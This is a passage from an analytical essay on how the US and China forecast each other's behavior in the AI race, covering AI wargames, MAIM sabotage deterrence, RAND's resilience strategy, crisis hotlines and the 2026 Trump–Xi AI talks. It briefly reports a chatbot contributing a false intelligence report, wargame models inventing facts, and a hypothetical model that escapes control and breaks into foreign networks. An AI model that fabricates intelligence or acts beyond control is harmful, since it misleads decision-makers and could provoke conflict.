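Officials caught the error just before the planned operation, when they examined the report more closely and discovered the chatbot's part in it, and they called the operation off. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, the source of the information about the cargo, did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, also did not immediately reply, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

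One source said that the report "almost started a war", which may be exaggerated. In 1993, the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none, and China was furious but did not fight. An armed boarding in the middle of a war would have been more dangerous than that agreed search. The *Yinhe* case shows that analysts can make this kind of mistake without AI, but in 2026 AI made it easy to turn a wrong answer into a professional-looking report.

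A second look by officials prevented the boarding, but the US military can't count on one every time. Schuler reports CNN's finding that the armed forces and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" to using AI. In an interview for a Chinese state newspaper, Shen Yi of Fudan University warned of the risks of putting speed before verification (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*). If the boarding had gone ahead, China's leaders would have seen armed Americans seizing a Chinese ship, and they might not have believed that a chatbot's mistake was the reason.

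The users of Snow Globe weren't very suspicious of AI either. In an April 2025 game, six people worked with AI assistants, and everyone who answered the survey afterward agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate". Only the player with the most experience writing prompts asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning. Brennan and colleagues argue that a model's tendency to make things up is a benefit in a wargame, because the model has to fill in details about invented countries. They are right about games, but an invented answer can do harm outside them. If an analyst put the reaction of an AI playing Beijing into the standard format, a reader could easily mistake it for an assessment based on intelligence about the real Beijing.

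### Which tasks suit a model?

The evidence best supports using AI models to suggest options. In the April 2025 Snow Globe game, players chose AI assistants with set dispositions, such as the Pacifist, which favored the least aggressive course, and the Aggressor, which favored the most aggressive. Three-quarters of those surveyed, probably three people out of four, said their assistant had suggested something they had not considered. These assistants were helping the players rather than playing their enemy, but the legal claim invented by the AI playing Russia similarly raised a possibility the attachés had not considered. Planners can prepare for such a move even if they don't know how likely Russia is to make it.

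Models are also good for running many variations of a game to see which assumption changes the result. Suppose that a model playing the Chinese government sabotages an American laboratory in 80 percent of runs when told that the American lead is permanent, and in 10 percent when told that China can catch up. The difference would suggest that analysts should look for evidence of whether Xi thinks China can catch up, though the percentages would not estimate the chance of real sabotage. Analysts should also repeat the runs with several models and different wording, in case the result comes from a quirk of one model or prompt.

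Nothing in these tests supports using a model to estimate the probability that China will attack, or to find out what Xi wants. The models are also a poor guide to whether a threat or a concession would work. Payne's models never backed down, so a government that relied on them might conclude that its rival never would, while one that relied on Mistral 7B might expect any rival to negotiate.

A blind trial would improve the evidence. Human specialists and a model would each play Beijing in the same scenarios, and other specialists would rate the transcripts for realism without knowing which came from the model. If the model did as well as the people, organizers would have a good reason to use it when they couldn't find enough human players. But a high rating would not show that the model's predictions were accurate. In September 1962, Kent's analysts would probably have rated a simulated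 Khrushchev who kept his missiles out of Cuba as very realistic, even though the real Khrushchev was deploying them there.

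## When does anticipating a rival lower the risk of war, and when does it raise it?

In the fall of 2020, American intelligence suggested that China's leaders feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, called his Chinese counterpart to tell him that none was coming, and called again in January, two days after rioters stormed the US Capitol. He later told the Senate he was certain President Trump had never intended to attack, and that it was his job to tell the Chinese so. Nobody knows whether China would have done anything dangerous without the calls. But American officials used what they knew about the fears of China's leaders to reassure them, when they could have used it to frighten them into a concession.

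Every proposed strategy for avoiding a war over AI relies on a forecast of how a rival will behave. The strategies differ in how accurate that forecast has to be and how much harm follows if it's wrong.

### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could still destroy the other after being attacked. Under MAIM, a state that wanted to dominate others through AI would expect them to sabotage its project, and so would not try.

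Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state making an all-out bid for superintelligence threatens other states because it could come to dominate them, or lose control of its system and endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project and, in the group's view, could do so fairly easily. A rival's agents could secretly degrade a training run, and if that failed, the rival could physically damage the data centers. To keep these threats from escalating, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell each other in advance how they would respond to specific provocations. They also want data centers to be far from cities, and rivals to have some view of what happens inside.

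For this to keep the peace, a rival must notice the bid in time and be willing to attack. The state making the bid must then back down, or at least accept the damage without starting a wider war. Analysts have little evidence about whether either state would act this way.

A forecast that a state will back down is less reliable when the threat is sabotage of its AI project than when it is nuclear attack. A nuclear threat can deter even when nobody is sure it will be carried out, but sabotage has to be very likely to succeed. Suppose a state's leaders value dominance at 100 more than holding back, and would lose 20 if saboteurs wrecked their project. If s is the chance that sabotage succeeds, trying for dominance is worth 100(1 − s) − 20s to them, so they give up only if s is above about 83 percent. If they would lose 1,000 instead, as they might in a nuclear attack, a 10 percent chance would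 be enough to deter them.

RAND researchers have been among MAIM's main critics. In the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller draws on the commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) and compares the problem to chess, in which a losing player might happily trade a rook for the opponent's queen. A state that is behind in AI might accept losing its own data centers if it could destroy the leader's. This makes its threat to sabotage the leader more believable, which helps MAIM. But it also means that a threat to retaliate in kind might not stop it from sabotaging a leader that wasn't seeking dominance.

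Michael Mazarr objects to great powers threatening to attack each other to enforce controls on AI. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) compelling but treats its threats as threats of preventive war. He would rely on restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer that MAIM already exists. If rivals can sabotage one another's projects and have reason to, agreeing on warnings and limits might make data centers safer, while refusing to discuss sabotage won't. IAPS separates this claim about how states behave from the claim that they ought to behave that way. But the first claim is hard to reconcile with the several "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence that Hendrycks and colleagues say are already under way, funded by some of the world's most powerful companies. The threat of sabotage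 hasn't deterred these projects, and no state is publicly known to have sabotaged one. Perhaps rivals don't yet see a company's project as a state's bid for dominance. If so, the strategy depends on when a company's project counts as such a bid, which no government has defined.

Even a clear line would be hard to enforce. Suppose a rival makes a real bid in one year out of 20, and an intelligence agency detects 90 percent of real bids but raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the other years. About two in three alarms would then be false, and a government that acted on all of them would mostly attack ordinary projects. IAPS adds that a very slow transition to superintelligence might never give the United States a decisive advantage, in which case there would be nothing worth going to war to prevent.

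MAIM therefore requires more from analysts than they can provide. Its advice about communication would be worth following even if the threat of sabotage deterred nobody.

### Matching the strategy to the rival

Mueller sorts the ways of preventing an attack on AI projects into three groups. A state can make an attack likely to fail, threaten to punish it, or make peace attractive enough that the rival doesn't want to attack. The table applies his argument to different kinds of rival.

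| Approach | Typical measures | Rival it suits | Rival it may not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt | Stronger defenses, concealment, spare capacity | One that attacks only if it expects to succeed | One that can try again and again at almost no cost |
| Threaten and respond | Retaliation, stated red lines | One with a lot to lose that expects to be caught | One that is desperate, or thinks it can stay hidden |
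| Reassure and reward | Openness, shared technology, trade | One that is afraid | One that wants to expand whatever it is offered |

The first approach also includes attacking the rival's weapons before it can use them. Mueller warns that such an attack could start a major war between the United States and China.

A government that misjudges its rival may choose a measure that makes things worse. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people. Mueller points out that putting likely targets near civilians can make a threat of retaliation more believable, because attacking them would be more likely to lead to escalation. Remote sites are the better choice if Beijing would attack only in desperation, since the attack may come anyway and fewer people would die. But they make an attack more tempting if Beijing would attack whenever the risks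 looked low.

The effect of vulnerability also depends on the rival. A leading country that leaves its data centers exposed may calm a frightened rival, which knows it could strike if the leader misbehaved, but may invite an attack from an ambitious one. Mueller adds that the United States would find it hard to leave its AI exposed on purpose, because the industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs to private companies.

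He doubts that reassurance alone would work between Washington and Beijing in the near future. Reputations change slowly, and a suspicious audience can almost always find a speech or an action that fits what it already believes. When words and actions conflict, rivals tend to believe the actions. Rewards work best if they continue only while both sides behave well, so that neither gains much by taking them and then breaking the deal.

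Mueller identifies a few measures that are safe with almost any rival. One is backup computing capacity, which gives a state little power to attack. Another is the ability to trace a secret attack to its source, which deters rivals from attacking secretly and protects innocent ones from blame. This ability mattered a great deal in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise.

### Preparing to be wrong

RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) has since developed this idea into a full strategy. It draws on developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, such as submarine-based missiles, which could survive a surprise attack, so neither superpower had to fire at the first sign of danger. Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI industry hard to cripple and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled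 weapons. It would not try to win the race to AGI or slow it down. The aim is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many choices open as possible.

This needs less foresight than MAIM, because a data center's backup power supply is useful whether the main supply fails because of Chinese sabotage, a criminal gang or a storm. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), also from RAND, similarly argues that resilience and risk management belong at the center of a competitive AI strategy.

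The Rideout strategy still requires planners to guess what a rival's future weapons will be. Protecting everything is expensive, and an attacker can target whatever is left unprotected. Mueller expects American companies to resist measures that make them less efficient unless the government convinces them of the danger. A rival might also think that a state making itself hard to sabotage was preparing a bid for dominance, just as a missile shield can look like preparation for a first strike. The strategy should worry anyone who believes in MAIM, because it weakens the threat on which MAIM depends.

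The Rideout strategy also benefits the United States more than China. Sturdier American data centers would not reassure a Chinese leader who thought an American lead was about to become permanent, because in the bargaining model he would still expect his chance of winning a later war (p2) to collapse. He would have less reason to attack if China could ride out the transition too, so the United States might be safer if China copied the strategy.

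### Warnings, hotlines and agreed signals

An accurate forecast of how a rival will react is most useful when acting on it takes little effort and carries little risk. On June 8, 1967, during Israel's war with its Arab neighbors, Israeli forces attacked the American spy ship *Liberty*. President Johnson sent aircraft toward the ship from carriers in the Mediterranean. His advisers realized that the Soviets might think the planes were joining the war, so Johnson used the new hotline to tell Moscow where the planes were going and why. Even if the advisers had been wrong about Soviet fears, the United States would have lost almost nothing by sending the message.

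Hotlines don't always work. In the Proud Prophet war game, each side used one to explain itself, but neither believed the other. China has also tended to cut contacts when a crisis makes them valuable. It canceled several military talks with the United States in August 2022, after the speaker of the House visited Taiwan. Its defense minister refused a call in February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon. An American planner should therefore expect Beijing to treat a hotline partly as a favor it can withdraw.

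Agreed signals can help when direct communication fails. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the Perry World House collection, suggest ways for a rival to tell military AI from civilian AI, such as separate hardware or verifiable watermarks. They think traditional arms control won't work, because the same software can manage a supply chain or a drone swarm, and inspectors with enough access to tell the difference would learn commercial and military secrets. They propose an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies would set common standards for military systems. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid exclusion from large markets.

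Standards like these could stop a rival from mistaking an ordinary data center for a weapons program. They would be less useful with AGI, which by most definitions could do civilian and military work on the same machines. A state could also follow the rules for years and break them when it had most to gain. Still, the standards would make it easier for analysts to stay calm about the many projects that are harmless.

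### What the Trump–Xi talks have produced

The American and Chinese governments began trying some of this in 2026. Trump and Xi agreed at their May meeting in Beijing to launch official talks on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a paper from CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University.

When Xi visited the White House in September, the US and China agreed on a channel for handling incidents involving AI. They also agreed to speed up work on communications for military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). But Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve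 the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the purpose of the dialogue on November 10 was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the US and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to be able to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

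A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that when the leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for cooperation on safety and Trump rejected global regulation of AI. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, since "involved" could mean anything from choosing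 a target to pressing a button when software prompts it.

The talks have produced a promise of a channel, a principle and a plan for more talks. Neither government has announced using the channel. If an American company lost control of a model that was breaking into networks abroad, officials would have to decide within hours whether to use it to warn Beijing. The warning might prevent China from mistaking the break-ins for an American attack, but it would also reveal a weakness in one of America's best models. If the two governments agreed beforehand on which incidents require an alert, the decision would be easier, and the absence of an alert would be stronger evidence that no such incident had occurred.

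The channel also depends on the wider relationship between the US and China. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls were unresolved in Shenzhen. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said new American limits on AI chips could strain the truce. If China responded to the next restriction by suspending talks, as it did after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, the channel could close before anyone had used it.

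Some Americans don't want the talks to go much further. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from the premise that AI could greatly increase a state's power. If that is right, a state that accepted limits on AI would give up a lot of power, especially if the other side cheated. But the two leaders have agreed to a channel for reporting accidents, which doesn't limit either side's AI, so the objection to their agreement is much weaker.

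### Can planning for a strike look like intending one?

Jacob Stokes's CNAS report on AGI became an unplanned test of this danger. The fifth of nine recommendations in its summary is an exercise on "when and how" Washington might step in to prevent a Chinese AGI. That recommendation doesn't mention bombing. The third is to set up diplomatic channels with China and allies and put AGI on the agenda.

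In the full report, Stokes asks officials to study strikes and warns them of the danger. Wilkins quotes him as saying that "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". The French site Developpez.com, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes him as calling this the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

The news coverage left out much of this. The headline on Wilkins's article said it was time to consider military strikes, and the article claimed that Stokes assumed AGI was inevitable. Stokes made no judgment about whether AGI would arrive and only asked readers to suppose that it would. A week later, Collins (2026) made the idea a command in the headline *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an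 AI-generated entry in an incident database, described Stokes's report as suggesting strikes and listed it as a hazard. A forum user called Hotznplotzn looked for Wilkins's quotations in the online version of the report and couldn't find them, so even readers who checked might not have seen how Stokes had qualified the idea.

A Chinese analyst who saw only the headlines would conclude that influential people in Washington wanted to bomb China. One who read the summary would find something milder but still worrying, because the phrase "when and how" omits the question of whether to act at all. Americans would probably be alarmed if a think tank close to the Chinese government proposed an exercise on when and how to stop OpenAI, even if it was only the fifth of nine recommendations.

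The best argument for such planning is that leaders often learn from it why they shouldn't attack. When the Kennedy and Johnson administrations studied an attack on China's nuclear program, officials found several reasons to hold back. A president who first considered a strike during a crisis might be more easily persuaded that it would work. The evidence that plans and exercises provoke rivals is also disputed, as the argument over Able Archer shows.

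Stokes's exercise would be worth holding, then, but its designers could make it safer. They could start by asking whether to intervene at all, and give diplomacy and restraint as much time as force. One team could play Chinese leaders who have just found out about the exercise. If that team started moving its AI chips or preparing to retaliate, the organizers would have some evidence of how the exercise itself could raise the risk of war. Keeping the exercise secret would avoid alarming headlines, but if the plan leaked, it would look worse than if it had been published.

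### Convincing leaders that AGI will be decisive

Researchers who want governments to take AI seriously often describe what its first owner could do. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors who overwhelmed the Aztecs. The warning is meant for Americans, but Chinese officials can read it too, and Burdette and Demelash found that the belief it describes is the one most likely to lead to a preventive attack.

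Mueller advises the state that is ahead not to oversell AGI's military potential when its rival is insecure. He admits that the US government has little say compared with companies that make large claims to attract investors. Weisiger (2025) also gives good grounds for smaller claims in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, arguing that AGI would probably bring military advantages, but that these are uncertain and easy to overstate, and that going first would help less than people expect.

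The September agreement may have made this harder. The White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Researchers use the term for something far beyond today's systems. A worried analyst in Beijing has to work out what a boast about leading in superintelligence means, since it might now mean only that American chatbots are better, or that a laboratory has made a historic breakthrough.

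Keeping leaders ignorant would also be risky, so it would be better to tell them early what AGI might do and what obstacles would remain, such as the difficulty of finding every submarine. Advisers can also emphasize the dangers both countries share, because in RAND's models of the race, fear of a shared disaster is what makes restraint possible. But emphasizing danger could backfire, because a government that trusts only itself with a dangerous technology may rush to build it first.

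### Using a rival's fears against it

A government that knows what frightens its rival can threaten it more effectively. In 1961 American satellites showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than Khrushchev had implied. That October, during a crisis over Berlin, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric said in a speech that the United States could hit back after a surprise attack at least as hard as the Soviets could strike first. His claim was accurate, but some historians think that exposing Soviet weakness in public was one of the reasons Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the next year, which led to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

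AI creates similar temptations. China's security minister has said that AI could endanger the Party's hold on power. American officials could take this as a reason to discuss shared risks, or as a sign of where to apply pressure. If the Americans applied pressure, Chinese officials would learn not to share their worries, and the new AI channel would become much less useful.

No rule can stop a government from misusing what it knows about a rival, including to coerce it. But a threatened state gives in only if it expects to be left alone afterward, which limits what coercion can achieve. Xi would have little reason to pause an AI project under threat if he expected more demands to follow anyway. So even a government that means to threaten its rival needs to know what would reassure that rival. Analysts who brief a president on Xi's fears could routinely include what would reassure him.

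### Preparing for the worst and causing it

Forecasting hostility can also provoke it. Suppose American analysts warn that China may sabotage an American AI company's laboratory. The company adds guards, cuts its outside connections and dismisses its Chinese researchers, while the government looks for ways to disable China's data centers first. Chinese analysts watching for signs of an American attack would see several at once. If China responded in the same way, the Americans would think their warning had been correct. Miles Brundage, who also wrote for the Perry World House collection, warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thinks its rival is close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent.

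Governments cannot safely ignore the worst case, as Pearl Harbor and the 1973 attack on Israel showed. But a government can choose precautions that threaten nobody, such as spare capacity, and explain those that might look threatening. It can also check alarming reports before acting on them, as American officials did just in time when a chatbot helped produce a false report about a Chinese ship. Most importantly, it can try to find out how its rival sees its precautions.

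Unofficial dialogues are one way to find out how a rival is likely to make decisions. Participants can speak more freely than diplomats because they don't commit their governments to anything. CISS and the Brookings Institution have run one on AI and security since October 2019, through some of the worst years in U.S.-China relations. *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (Chase and Marcellino, 2025) suggests semi-official talks, expert working groups and other small steps to build confidence.

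Some evidence from the Cold War suggests that such talks can change minds. In the 1960s, at the Pugwash conferences and other private meetings, American scientists argued to their Soviet counterparts that missile defenses would speed up the arms race. Many Soviet officials thought this was absurd, because defenses protect people. Premier Alexei Kosygin rejected the argument when the Americans made it to him in 1967. Five years later the two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defenses. Historians give the scientists part of the credit, though the Soviets also had reason to fear that American defenses would be better than theirs.

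Unofficial talks may work less well with China today. Xi has concentrated power, and scholars who meet Americans may have little access to him or may be afraid to report bad news. Some participants will be there to collect intelligence or repeat an official line. A joint exercise makes it harder to stick to an official line, because people have to react to events they didn't expect. In the simulation Swaine helped to organize, the Chinese team's reaction exposed the misunderstanding.

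The organizers of a joint exercise could measure whether it helps each side understand the other. They could give both sides a list of moves, such as putting a data center underground or recalling researchers from abroad, and ask how threatening they find each one and how threatening they think the other side finds it. Comparing each side's guesses with the other's answers would show where it misjudges its rival, and repeating the test a year later would show whether the guesses had improved. The participants would then have to persuade officials in Washington and Beijing who had not taken part.
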